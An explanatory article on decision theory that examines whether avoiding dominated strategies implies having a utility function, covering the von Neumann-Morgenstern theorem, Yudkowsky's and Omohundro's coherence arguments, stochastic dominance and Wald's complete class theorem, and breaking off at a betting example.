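# Testing for a Utility Function with Dominated Strategies, and Why the Result Depends on What Counts as One Choice

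## What are a dominated strategy and a utility function, and how is one used to test for the other?

In decision theory and game theory, a strategy is dominated if another available strategy turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in at least one case. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an observer can represent an agent's choices as picking the highest number, or the highest expected number when chance is involved. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers and firms, philosophers use them to spell out what rational preference requires, and some computer scientists have used them to predict how advanced AI systems would behave.

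It is often claimed that an agent behaves as if it had a utility function if it avoids dominated strategies, which are worse by its own standards than something else it could have chosen. If this is true, an observer can test whether a utility function fits an agent by looking for dominated choices in its behavior.

### Strategies, payoffs and dominance

A strategy, or plan, is a full specification of what an agent will do at every decision it might face. For an agent with a single decision to make, the strategies are just the available actions. Each strategy yields a payoff in each state of the world, where a state is one way that things outside the agent's control might stand. Suppose a street vendor must choose this evening what to stock tomorrow, without knowing the weather, and expects these profits in dollars:

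| Stock | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 60 | 30 |
| Cold drinks | 30 | 50 |
| Newspapers | 30 | 20 |

Umbrellas strictly dominate newspapers because they earn more in both kinds of weather. Cold drinks only weakly dominate newspapers, because the two earn the same in the rain and drinks earn more on a dry day. Strict dominance requires a better payoff in every state, while weak dominance requires a payoff that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

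Umbrellas and drinks do not dominate each other. Choosing sensibly between them requires a view on how likely rain is and how much a bad day would hurt. A state-by-state comparison uses neither, which is much of the appeal of dominance as a standard. We can rule out newspapers by assuming only that the vendor prefers more money to less and that the choice of stock does not affect the weather.

In game theory, the other players' actions take the place of the weather. *Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines dominance this way and adds that the dominating strategy may be randomized. Its worked example eliminates one of the opponent's three actions because it is dominated. Against the remaining two, one of the player's options has payoffs of 2 and 4, a second has 5 and 1, and a third has 1 and 9, so neither the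 second nor the third dominates the first. But tossing a coin to choose between the second and third gives average payoffs of 3 and 5, which are better than 2 and 4. This argument works only if averaging payoffs makes sense, which depends on what kind of numbers they are.

### Ordinal and expected utility

An ordinal utility function records only the order of preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 2 and −5. The gaps between the numbers and the averages of them carry no information. For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the agent can rank them all from best to worst, ties allowed. It does not exist for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, because tea's number would have to be larger than itself.

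Choices under risk call for more. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, explains that in this scheme outcomes have utilities and acts have expected utilities. The sizes of the gaps between utilities now matter, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

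If the vendor's utility is simply profit and the probability of rain is p, umbrellas have an expected utility of 30 + 30p, drinks 50 − 20p and newspapers 20 + 10p. Drinks are best when p is below 0.4 and umbrellas when it is above. Newspapers are never best, whatever the value of p. The same goes for a cautious vendor who cares less about each further dollar, provided that more money always has higher utility, because a strictly dominated option has the lower number in every state and so the lower average. (A weakly dominated option can tie, though only for an agent who gives zero probability to the states where it does worse. A vendor certain of rain would be indifferent between drinks and newspapers.)

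An agent that maximizes expected utility avoids options that are strictly dominated according to its own utility function. The dominance test relies on the converse claim, which is much harder to show, that an agent that avoids dominated options has a utility function.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the best-known account of when a utility function exists. They stated four axioms about an agent's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes, each with a probability.

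- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It never simply fails to compare them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
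- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third thing, C, is mixed into both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if ranking all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function gives the same order as the agent's preferences.

Suppose a traveller prefers Lisbon to Oslo and Oslo to staying at home. Give Lisbon the number 1 and home the number 0, then offer a choice between Oslo for certain and a lottery that yields Lisbon with probability p and home otherwise. The traveller takes the lottery at p = 1 and Oslo at p = 0, and the preference must flip somewhere in between, as the textbook section *Preferences and Utility* explains. If it flips at 0.7, the traveller is indifferent between Oslo and the lottery at that point, and the utility of Oslo is 0.7. Independence allows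 us to substitute that lottery for Oslo within other lotteries. A coin toss between Oslo and home is therefore as good to the traveller as a coin toss between the 70 per cent lottery and home, which gives a 35 per cent chance of Lisbon. The expected utility of the original toss is also 0.35. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of Lisbon, and the traveller prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

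The utilities are derived from the agent's preferences. Mathematicians call a result of this kind a representation theorem. It guarantees that a utility function can describe the agent's choices, but leaves open whether the agent computes, stores or even knows of one. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay on why anyone should reason with expected utilities, gives the example of a hospital administrator. He funds every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every measure that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on offer falls in between. His decisions fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit one of $590,000, though he may have no price in mind and may find the idea offensive.

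Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In Yudkowsky's adaptation of a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Set the utility of getting nothing at zero. The first preference then requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)

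and halving both sides gives

0.5 × u($1 million) > 0.45 × u($5 million)

which is the opposite of the second preference. No utility function over amounts of money fits both, however cautious the person may be.

The words "over amounts of money" matter in that sentence because the theorem applies to outcomes, and someone has to define what an outcome includes. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, adopts the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description of the options cover "everything that matters to the agent". *Preferences and Utility* likewise treats any taste for gambling as part of the outcomes.

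### From the theorem to a test

Neither the four axioms nor the theorem mentions dominated strategies. A person who rejects independence breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but may reasonably ask why that is bad. The dominance test grew out of an attempt to answer that question by showing how breaking the axiom could leave the person worse off.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro attempted this in 2007, in a paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, and in a talk of the same title. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms, and that a stronger argument is that a system which disobeys them will be worse off. He therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit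 from the agent's own point of view. Circular preferences are one example, since they can send an agent driving from city to city and back to where it started. Another is a set of bets that loses money however the roulette wheel spins. He concluded that an agent with no vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent", by which he meant one that maximizes expected utility.

Omohundro also said in the talk that such an agent must have a utility function and a probability distribution, and that it represents the two separately. This claim about the agent's internal structure goes beyond his conclusion, which is only about how the agent must behave.

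Yudkowsky's essay did much to spread the idea, partly through a pizza-swapping example in which circular tastes cost the eater a penny. Its treatment of the Allais choices shows better how a broken axiom is supposed to lead to a dominated strategy. A coin toss decides whether a person gets nothing (heads) or plays a gamble (tails), and a switch sets the gamble. Position A pays $1 million for certain, and position B gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the person faces a 50 per cent chance of $1 million or a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, prefers the second, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The person now prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have saved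 a penny on heads and two pennies on tails, so the person's strategy is strictly dominated.

Yudkowsky states the general lesson twice. If people are not wantonly giving up things they say they want, "we can see your behavior as corresponding to this shape", the shape being expected utility. And if nobody can see their behaviour that way, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". These are the two directions in which people use the test:

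- if no utility function fits an agent, the agent follows some dominated strategy;
- if an agent follows no dominated strategy, some utility function fits it.

Yudkowsky's two sentences are contrapositives of each other, so they make the same claim, although he joins them with "conversely". An observer who has ruled out every utility function can use one to predict a mistake, and an observer who finds no mistakes can use the other to attribute a utility function to the agent. The true converse, that an agent with a utility function avoids dominated strategies, is the easier result that the vendor's table illustrated.

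Other writers have stated the claim in ways that are not quite equivalent. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, summarized it before arguing that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. His summary was that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be executing a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is never worse and is certainly better in at least one situation. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) says that a system either maximizes some utility function or is "throwing away resources". Smith (2008), summarizing Omohundro's proof in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, describes the penalty as an unlimited loss of resources to someone else.

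The last version differs from the others. A dominated strategy doesn't require an exploiter, and the loss may be two pennies. In Smith's account of how an agent loses by misvaluing a lottery, the exploiter profits on average, and comes out ahead almost surely only after many repetitions. With a lucky run, the agent would gain from the same trades. Making them is a poor bet, but it isn't a dominated strategy, because it pays off in some states of the world.

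Critics have denied that any theorem proves the claim without assuming complete preferences from the start. Yudkowsky himself describes his examples as intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, and names the complete class theorem, a result by the statistician Abraham Wald, as the real argument. A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* says that the essay never mentions the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and that readers who think the debate is about that theorem have misunderstood it.

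Even if the claim is true, we have to make some decisions before applying it to an agent, as another of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have 3 more apples and the same number of oranges, so her strategy looks dominated. No utility function that rises with the number of apples fits all three trades.

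To reach that verdict, the tester has to specify three things. The first is an admissible class, the set of candidate utility functions, because these trades would benefit someone who wanted fewer apples. The second is a choice unit, the stretch of behaviour that counts as one choice, because the sequence of trades is dominated but no single trade is. The third is an outcome description, the features that determine whether two results count as the same. If Alice enjoys bartering, she ends up with 5 apples, an orange and three enjoyable trades, which is not obviously worse than 8 apples and an orange.

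## By whose standard is a strategy dominated?

Selling newspapers was a dominated strategy for the street vendor because umbrellas earned more dollars on both rainy and dry days. We knew this from a table of payoffs, which were in dollars because we assumed that the vendor wants dollars. An observer trying to find out whether an agent has a utility function has no such table. Dominance compares payoffs, and payoffs come from a utility function, so the test seems to presuppose what it is meant to establish.

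Some tests of consistency avoid this problem by starting with more information. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) study how a decision maker might justify a set of decisions, in a model that takes the states of the world and the utilities as given. An observer with this information can draw up the payoff table before seeing any decisions. Someone who infers from an agent's dominated strategy that no utility function fits the agent can't do this. If the strategy is dominated according to one utility function, another might still fit, so the inference holds only if the strategy is dominated according to every utility function worth considering.

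### The test

The observer begins by fixing choice units, an outcome description and an admissible class of utility functions, U. Each candidate u in U assigns a number to every outcome, which turns the agent's options into a payoff table. An option is dominated relative to u if another available option weakly dominates it in that table. Tossing a coin to choose between two options counts as an available option too, except where the text says otherwise. The test is then as follows:

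- The behaviour passes if there is some u in U relative to which no chosen option is dominated.
- The behaviour fails if, for every u in U, at least one chosen option is dominated relative to u.

A critic who finds a single u under which the agent looks foolish has therefore shown very little. Alice's fruit trades look foolish to anyone who values apples, but she may pass if U includes a function that decreases as the number of apples increases. To fail, she also doesn't have to make the same mistake under every candidate. Her first trade might be a mistake under one candidate and her third under another, and she fails as long as she makes some mistake under each.

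U can't include every utility function. If it includes a constant function, say one that assigns 7 to every outcome, then no option is better than another relative to that function, so nothing is dominated and all behaviour passes. Cheng and Börgers (2023) run into this problem in *Dominance and Optimality*, which develops a general theory of dominance. One of their applications, to lotteries over money, admits every utility function that never decreases with money. This includes the constant function, so no lottery is strictly better than another for all the admissible functions, and their theorem about strict dominance is vacuously true. For a related comparison between sources of information, they suggest a narrower class that leaves out the flat cases, so that a perfectly informative source strictly dominates a useless one.

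The tester has to exclude more than the constant function. A function that gives 1 to winning a Nobel Prize and 0 to everything else is not constant, but it gives the same value to apples, oranges and pennies, so it is consistent with anything an agent does with them. To reach a verdict, the tester has to assume that the agent cares about some of the differences between the outcomes at stake.

Under certainty there is only one state, so an option is dominated relative to u exactly when another available option has a higher u. The undominated options are therefore the ones that maximize u. Passing the test means that every choice maximizes the same u in U, so the behaviour is rationalizable. Under certainty, then, an agent whose choices are undominated relative to some u does have a utility function, but this only restates the premise, which nobody could check without already having a u that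 fits.

Under uncertainty, avoiding dominated options is a weaker condition than maximizing. Suppose the vendor runs two stalls on the same day. At the first, profits are as before, so if utility is profit and p is the probability of rain, umbrellas are best only if p is at least 0.4. At the second stall drinks cost $2 more to supply, so they earn $28 in the rain and $48 on a dry day. The vendor stocks umbrellas at the first stall and drinks at the second. Neither choice is dominated. But drinks are best at the second stall only if

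48 − 20p ≥ 30 + 30p, so p is at most 0.36.

No single opinion about the weather makes both choices best. Swapping the stock between the stalls would earn $2 more in either weather, so an observer who treated the two stalls as one choice would instead find the strategy dominated. Some theorems connect the two conditions, but they need further assumptions.

### Three pizza swaps

The pizza example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* shows how much the test's result depends on the admissible class. An eater prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. He ends up with the mushroom slice he would have received anyway, and one penny less.

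Let each swap be a choice unit, let an outcome consist of a slice and an amount of money, and call the eater's original amount m. A utility function that fits the three swaps must satisfy

u(pineapple, m − 1¢) ≥ u(mushroom, m)

u(onion, m − 1¢) ≥ u(pineapple, m − 1¢)

u(mushroom, m − 1¢) ≥ u(onion, m − 1¢).

Chaining these together gives

u(mushroom, m − 1¢) ≥ u(mushroom, m).

This describes, without contradiction, someone who likes mushroom pizza at least as much with a penny less in his pocket. We can even make every swap a strict improvement by assigning a utility of 0 to the original slice with all the money, then 1, 2 and 3 to the slices that follow. A contradiction appears only if we require U to increase with money.

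No numbers could fit the circular preferences the eater says he has, with or without the penny. But the test applies to what he does, and he never has to choose between pineapple and mushrooms at the same price. If all three swaps were free, accepting them would imply only that the three slices have equal utility, and an eater who doesn't care about toppings might well accept a swap whenever someone offered one. The penny rules out this indifference, given the assumption that more money is better.

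Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his argument assumes the eater prefers more money to less. He adds that the penny can stand for the time lost moving slices around, which an effective agent could have used for something else. This is reasonable, but it replaces an assumption about money with one about time. Either way, the tester must assume something about the agent's wants in order to show that they are inconsistent.

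Could the tester get this premise by watching the eater a little longer? Suppose we offer him the chance to throw a penny away, and he keeps it. This shows that

u(mushroom, m) ≥ u(mushroom, m − 1¢).

Combined with the three swaps, it implies that all four outcomes have the same utility, so a function that is flat over toppings and pennies fits everything he has done. A choice shows only that the option taken was at least as good as the one refused, since the agent may have been indifferent and had to take something. More observations of the same kind only add inequalities that a flat function satisfies, so the strict preference for money has to come from U.

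### The same ranking with different numbers

So far the dispute has been about the order of outcomes, in particular whether more money is better than less. The verdict can also change when everybody agrees on the order. Consider three options whose results depend on which of two states obtains:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T | best | worst |
| M | middle | middle |
| B | worst | best |

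If the best outcome has a utility of 3, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, then tossing a fair coin to choose between T and B has an expected utility of 1.5 in each state, while M has 1, so M is dominated. If the middle outcome has a utility of 2 instead, M is no longer dominated. Choosing T with probability q and B otherwise has an expected utility of 3q in state 1 and 3(1 − q) in state 2. To do as well as M in both states, q would have to be at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, which is impossible. M is then the best choice for an agent who thinks the states equally likely, because it has a utility of 2, while T and B each have an expected utility of 1.5. Cheng and Börgers use the same structure, with utilities of 1 for the best outcome, 0 for the worst, and either 0.4 or 0.7 for the middle one.

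Both sets of numbers rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they differ in whether the middle outcome is above or below the halfway point between the other two. Suppose the outcomes are $3, $1 and nothing. For someone who values each dollar equally, M is a mistake. For someone whose utility is the square root of the amount, the utilities are about 1.73, 1 and 0, so the coin toss between T and B is worth only about 0.87 and M is a sensible precaution. A person who chooses M therefore fails if the tester admits only the first kind of utility function, but passes if the tester admits every function that increases with money.

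This difference depends on allowing coin tosses. If the agent can choose only T, M or B outright, neither T nor B dominates M under any numbers that respect the ranking, because each does worse than M in one state. The ranking alone then settles whether one option dominates another. Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, introduced a notion of dominance for an observer who knows the ranking but nothing about the gaps. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, restates it roughly as follows. An option is dominated if, for every set of states to which the agent might have narrowed things down, some other single option is at least as good in every state in the set and better in at least one.

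M passes this check. T is better than M if the agent is sure of state 1, and B is better if the agent is sure of state 2, but neither is at least as good as M in both states. A fourth option, L, yields the worst outcome in state 1 and the middle outcome in state 2. T is better than L if the agent is sure of state 1, and B is better if the agent is sure of state 2. If both states are possible, M is better than L because it yields a better outcome in state 1 and the same outcome in state 2, so L is dominated whatever numbers we attach to the ranking.

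Guarino extends the notion to games in which players move one after another, and proves that a strategy is undominated in this extended sense exactly when it is optimal for some beliefs and some utility function that fits the player's ranking of outcomes. An experimenter could therefore test whether people choose rationally in a game without knowing their utility functions or assuming anything about their attitudes to risk. But Guarino assumes that players rank all the outcomes completely and transitively, and so takes an ordinal utility function for granted. The test shows only whether some beliefs and some utility gaps between outcomes would make the strategy optimal.

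Under Börgers's notion, the agent's beliefs can also keep a strategy from being dominated. Suppose the vendor can stock only drinks or newspapers. Both earn the same in the rain, but drinks earn more on a dry day. Newspapers are dominated relative to every utility function that increases with profit, so a vendor who stocks them fails the test set out above. They are not dominated in Börgers's sense, because a vendor who was certain of rain would have no reason to prefer drinks.

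### Dominance for every increasing utility function

When the probabilities are known, an observer can compare gambles for a whole class of utility functions at once. Cheng and Börgers define one option as dominating another when it does better regardless of certain specifics, which may be the agent's beliefs or, in a choice among lotteries, the agent's utility function. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that never decreases with money. Equivalently, its chance of exceeding any given amount is at least as high.

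The reason is easy to see if the prizes are $0, $1 and $2. Expected utility can be written as

EU = u(0) + P(at least $1) × [u(1) − u(0)] + P(at least $2) × [u(2) − u(1)].

If u never decreases, neither bracket is negative, so a lottery with higher chances of reaching both $1 and $2 has at least as high an expected utility. If instead a lottery has a lower chance of reaching one of those amounts, a u that jumps at that amount and is flat elsewhere ranks it lower. If u strictly increases with money, a stochastically dominated lottery is strictly worse than the one that dominates it, unless the two are identical. The dominated lottery is therefore worse by the standard of anyone who wants more money, however cautious or reckless.

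Stochastic dominance is less demanding than state-by-state dominance. Suppose the payoffs of two gambles depend on the same fair coin toss. The first pays $10 on heads and $20 on tails, and the second pays $21 on heads and $10 on tails. The second doesn't dominate the first state by state, because it pays less on tails. But it gives an even chance of $10 or $21, which everyone who likes money should prefer to an even chance of $10 or $20.

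Cheng and Börgers also give an example in which a choice is wrong for every increasing utility function, though no single alternative is always the right one. There are three lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 | Chance of $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lottery 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

Neither lottery 1 nor lottery 2 stochastically dominates lottery 3, because lottery 1 has a lower chance of paying at least $1 and lottery 2 never pays $2. If the utility of $0 is 0, the utility of $1 is x, and the utility of $2 is 1, the expected utilities of lotteries 1, 2, and 3 are 1/2, x, and x/3 + 2/9. Lottery 1 beats lottery 3 whenever x is below 5/6, and lottery 2 beats it whenever x is above 1/3, so at least one of them beats it for every possible x. If we compare the lotteries by expected utility, someone who picks lottery 3 therefore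 fails the test for the class of all increasing functions. The observer can be sure the choice is a mistake without knowing whether the person should have taken the gamble or the certain dollar.

If mixtures are allowed, we can again single out one lottery as dominated. Playing lottery 1 with probability 2/3 and lottery 2 with probability 1/3 gives an equal chance of each prize, which stochastically dominates lottery 3.

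More behaviour counts as dominated when the class of admissible functions is smaller. Second-order stochastic dominance uses only increasing functions that are also concave, meaning that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Neither lottery 1 nor lottery 2 dominates the other for all increasing functions, since some people like a gamble. But if U contains only functions for which each further dollar adds strictly less, x is above 1/2 and lottery 1 is worse than the certain dollar. Someone who takes lottery 1 instead of the dollar then fails the test, though they would pass if U contained all increasing functions.

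### Dominance for an agent with circular preferences

Testing for stochastic dominance doesn't require identifying the agent's utility function, but it still assumes that the agent wants more money. A critic of these arguments has asked why the pizza eater should judge his behaviour by that assumption. Losing a penny for nothing is bad for someone with consistent preferences, but the eater lost his through a series of swaps that he approved of. He seems worse off if we compare the beginning with the end, but better off if we follow the swaps one by one. If his preferences conflict, it is unclear why he should correct the ones about pizza and keep the one about money.

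The critic supports this with an example about prices. Suppose that someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, no matter how many apples and dollars she has. She is then indifferent to trading $2 for an apple and to trading that apple for $1, so she is implicitly indifferent to losing a dollar. Repeating these trades shows that she is indifferent between any two amounts of money and, because apples exchange for dollars, between any two amounts of apples. The only utility function that fits all her indifferences is constant over apples and dollars, and relative to that function she has lost nothing. She could call it an improvement to make her preferences more consistent, or just as well to make them less consistent.

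The critic acknowledges that people with slightly inconsistent preferences do not seem to be indifferent to everything. They also seem to become more consistent over time. Presumably they hold some preferences more firmly than others, and would sooner revise their opinion of pineapple than decide that money is worthless. If so, the argument works on people because they revise the preferences they hold less firmly. It is not obvious that every agent with circular preferences would do the same.

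In a debate over whether theorems support the dominance argument, a participant who thought they did remarked that it isn't clear what a dominated strategy would be when preferences are intransitive, and that one would have to argue from money pumps instead. Suppose the pizza eater can choose any one of the three slices for free. Whichever he takes, he prefers one of the others, so by his own preferences he can't avoid choosing a dominated option.

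His opponent in the debate replied that a strategy is dominated if its result is worse than some other available result in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. This definition doesn't use an overall ranking, and the original pizza swaps fit it. The eater cares about toppings and money, and if he had refused every swap, he would have had the same mushroom topping and one more penny. His circular taste in toppings doesn't affect this comparison, because the topping is the same either way.

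This definition answers the narrow form of the objection because it doesn't require a utility function over combinations of pizza and money, or even transitive preferences over them. But it does require that preferences not be cyclic within the respects that decide the case. In the free choice among three slices, topping is the only respect at issue and the eater's ranking of toppings is cyclic, so whatever he chooses again counts as dominated.

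The definition also needs a list of the respects the agent cares about and which direction is better in each. If one result is worse than another in some listed respect and better in none, every utility function that increases in each respect gives it a lower utility. Defining dominance this way therefore amounts to running the formal test with an admissible class of functions that all increase in the listed respects. The choice of that class is still an assumption about the agent.

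Whether that makes the reasoning circular depends on where the list comes from. If the observer infers it from the swaps themselves, the eater's willingness to pay is some evidence that a penny doesn't matter to him, and the observer has no grounds for calling him irrational. Independent evidence can provide those grounds. For example, if the eater counts his change afterwards and is annoyed to find a penny missing, the observer has a reason to include money on the list.

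## Does avoiding dominated strategies guarantee that some utility function fits?

Several theorems show that an undominated option maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. They support the dominance test, but each assumes the agent already has numerical payoffs or a complete ranking of outcomes. The guarantee fails for an agent that can't rank its outcomes, and it can also fail when there are infinitely many states.

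### When the payoffs are known

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument behind his examples, comes from statistics. Suppose an inspector tests one item from a batch and then ships or scraps the batch. The test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the batch is good or bad. Shipping a bad batch costs $1,000, and so does scrapping a good one. The inspector can follow one of four rules, with these expected losses in dollars:

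| Rule | Good batch | Bad batch |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always scrap | 1,000 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 200 | 200 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 800 | 800 |

Doing the opposite is dominated by following the test. Each of the other three rules is best for some prior, meaning the probabilities the inspector assigns to the states before seeing the test result. Always shipping has the lowest average loss if the probability of a good batch is above 0.8, always scrapping if it is below 0.2, and following the test if it is in between.

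Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that this pattern is general. He called a rule's expected loss in each state its risk, and a rule that minimizes average risk for some prior a Bayes solution. Under weak conditions, for every rule that is not a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher in any state. The two rules can't have the same risk in every state, because then the first would minimize the same average and also be a Bayes solution. So every rule that is not a Bayes solution is dominated, and an inspector who avoids dominated rules acts as if she assigned probabilities to the states and minimized her expected loss.

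An inspector who only wants to limit the damage in the worst case will follow the test, as would someone who thought good and bad batches equally likely. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes more generally that a person who uses Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility theory and still always choose as if she were maximizing expected utility.

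This can matter in markets. An investor who dislikes unknown odds may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected utility maximizer would do. Limit orders commit investors in advance to a response to each price. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, show that if the investor trades through limit orders, an observer can't distinguish the investor's behaviour from expected utility maximization.

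Pearce (1984) proved a similar result for finite games in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. An action is a best response to some belief about the other players exactly when no mixture of actions strictly dominates it. It is easy to show that a strictly dominated action is never a best response. If a mixture does better than the action whatever the other players do, its expected payoff is higher under any belief about them, so at least one action in the mixture must also have a higher expected payoff than the dominated action.

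For the other half, we have to find a belief knowing only that no dominating mixture exists. In the earlier example, option T gives the best outcome in state 1 and the worst in state 2, B does the reverse, and M gives the middle outcome in both. If the best, middle and worst outcomes have utilities of 3, 2 and 0, we can plot each option as a point, with its utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and in state 2 on the vertical axis. T is at (3, 0), M at (2, 2) and B at (0, 3), and their mixtures fill the triangle between them.

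Everything better than M in both states lies above and to the right of M. No mixture strictly dominates M, so the triangle doesn't overlap with this region. Both shapes are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. By the separating hyperplane theorem, we can therefore draw a straight line between them, in this case

(utility in state 1) + (utility in state 2) = 4.

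T and B lie below the line, because their coordinates add up to 3. The line gives the two states equal weight. These weights are the belief we were looking for, because M is the best option when the states are equally likely. If the middle outcome were worth only 1, the coin toss between T and B would dominate M, as in the earlier example. No such line would then exist, and no belief would make M the best option.

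Cheng and Börgers reverse this argument, using an idea from the economist Peter Fishburn. For each possible belief, they plot how far each rival option is ahead of M. If M is never best, then at least one rival is ahead under every belief, so no point lies in the corner where every rival is level or behind. A line separates the points from that corner, and its weights give a mixture of the rivals that dominates M. This proof needs only a finite list of options. We can replace the beliefs with a much larger set of possibilities, such as all increasing utility functions over money. We can also replace the states with the members of a society, and the probabilities with weights on people, to study which policies maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utility.

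By the general theorem, an option that no mixture weakly dominates is optimal in at least one situation. A situation here is a possible belief or utility function of the agent. If situations are beliefs about finitely many states, the option is optimal for a belief that gives every state a positive probability. If, in addition, no mixture of other options duplicates it, there is a situation in which it is the only best option.

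For strict dominance, Cheng and Börgers also need the set of situations to include its own boundary, and they give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Two gambles pay y₁ and y₂, and a third option, doing nothing, pays zero. The possible pairs (y₁, y₂) come as close as we like to (1, −1), but every pair that sums to zero has a positive y₂. One of the gambles therefore always pays a positive amount, so doing nothing is never best. But it is only weakly dominated, because no mixture does better in every situation. A mixture that favours the first gamble loses money at pairs near (−1, 1), one that favours the second loses money near (1, −1), and an even mixture pays zero when the pair sums to zero.

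All of these theorems take the payoffs as given. The inspector's losses were already in dollars, and the theorem supplied only her prior. The theorem also guarantees a prior only for each choice separately. The street vendor with two stalls made two undominated choices, each best for some probability of rain, but no single probability made both best.

### When only the order of outcomes is known

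An observer who knows how an agent ranks outcomes, but not how strongly it prefers one to another, can choose the utilities as well as the probabilities, which makes it very easy to find a utility function that fits. Ledyard (1984), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, proved a result of this kind for Bayesian games, in which players have private information and assign prior probabilities to what the others might know. The players are in Bayesian equilibrium if each one's strategy maximizes expected utility given those probabilities and the others' strategies.

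Ledyard showed that for any such game with positive priors, and any undominated strategy for each player, some increasing transformation of each player's utility function makes those strategies an equilibrium. An increasing transformation changes the numbers but keeps their order, like moving the utility of M's outcome from 1 to 2. He concluded that the behaviour Bayesian equilibrium can explain is "almost anything". An economist who knows only the order of the players' payoffs can therefore refute the hypothesis only by observing a player use a dominated strategy.

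The dominance test depends on this guarantee. But the economist picks the utility numbers after seeing the strategies, so we learn very little from finding numbers that fit about how much each player cares about one outcome compared with another.

When the observer knows the probabilities, a stronger result covers choices from many menus. Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, showed that a choice function, which specifies what an agent would choose from each menu, either fits expected utility or is "ex ante dominated for some prior". The prior assigns probabilities to the menus, so before the agent knows which menu it will face, its choice function amounts to one large lottery. If expected utility doesn't fit, then for some prior this lottery is stochastically dominated by one the agent could have had by choosing differently.

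In a version of the Allais choices, a person takes a certain $1 million over a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. From another menu, she takes a 44 per cent chance of $5 million over a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. (The original puzzle has 45 per cent, which would allow her to be exactly indifferent in both cases.) If getting nothing has a utility of zero, her first choice requires u($1 million) to be at least 0.9 × u($5 million), and her second requires it to be at most 0.88 × u($5 million).

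Neither choice is stochastically dominated. But suppose she has a 35 per cent chance of facing the first menu and a 65 per cent chance of facing the second:

| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of at least $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | 28.6% | 63.6% |
| The opposite choices | 31.5% | 64.0% |

She would have done better on both counts by making the opposite choice from each menu. The observer can find the mistake only by evaluating her two choices as one plan and assuming that she wants more money. The theorem provides no reason to expect anyone to face these menus with these probabilities.

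### Betting against an unknown integer

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a forum post, tries to state the informal claim precisely and then disproves it with the following game. A player can refuse to play and get nothing. If she plays, she names a positive whole number, and she wins unless it matches a hidden number fixed in advance. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing.

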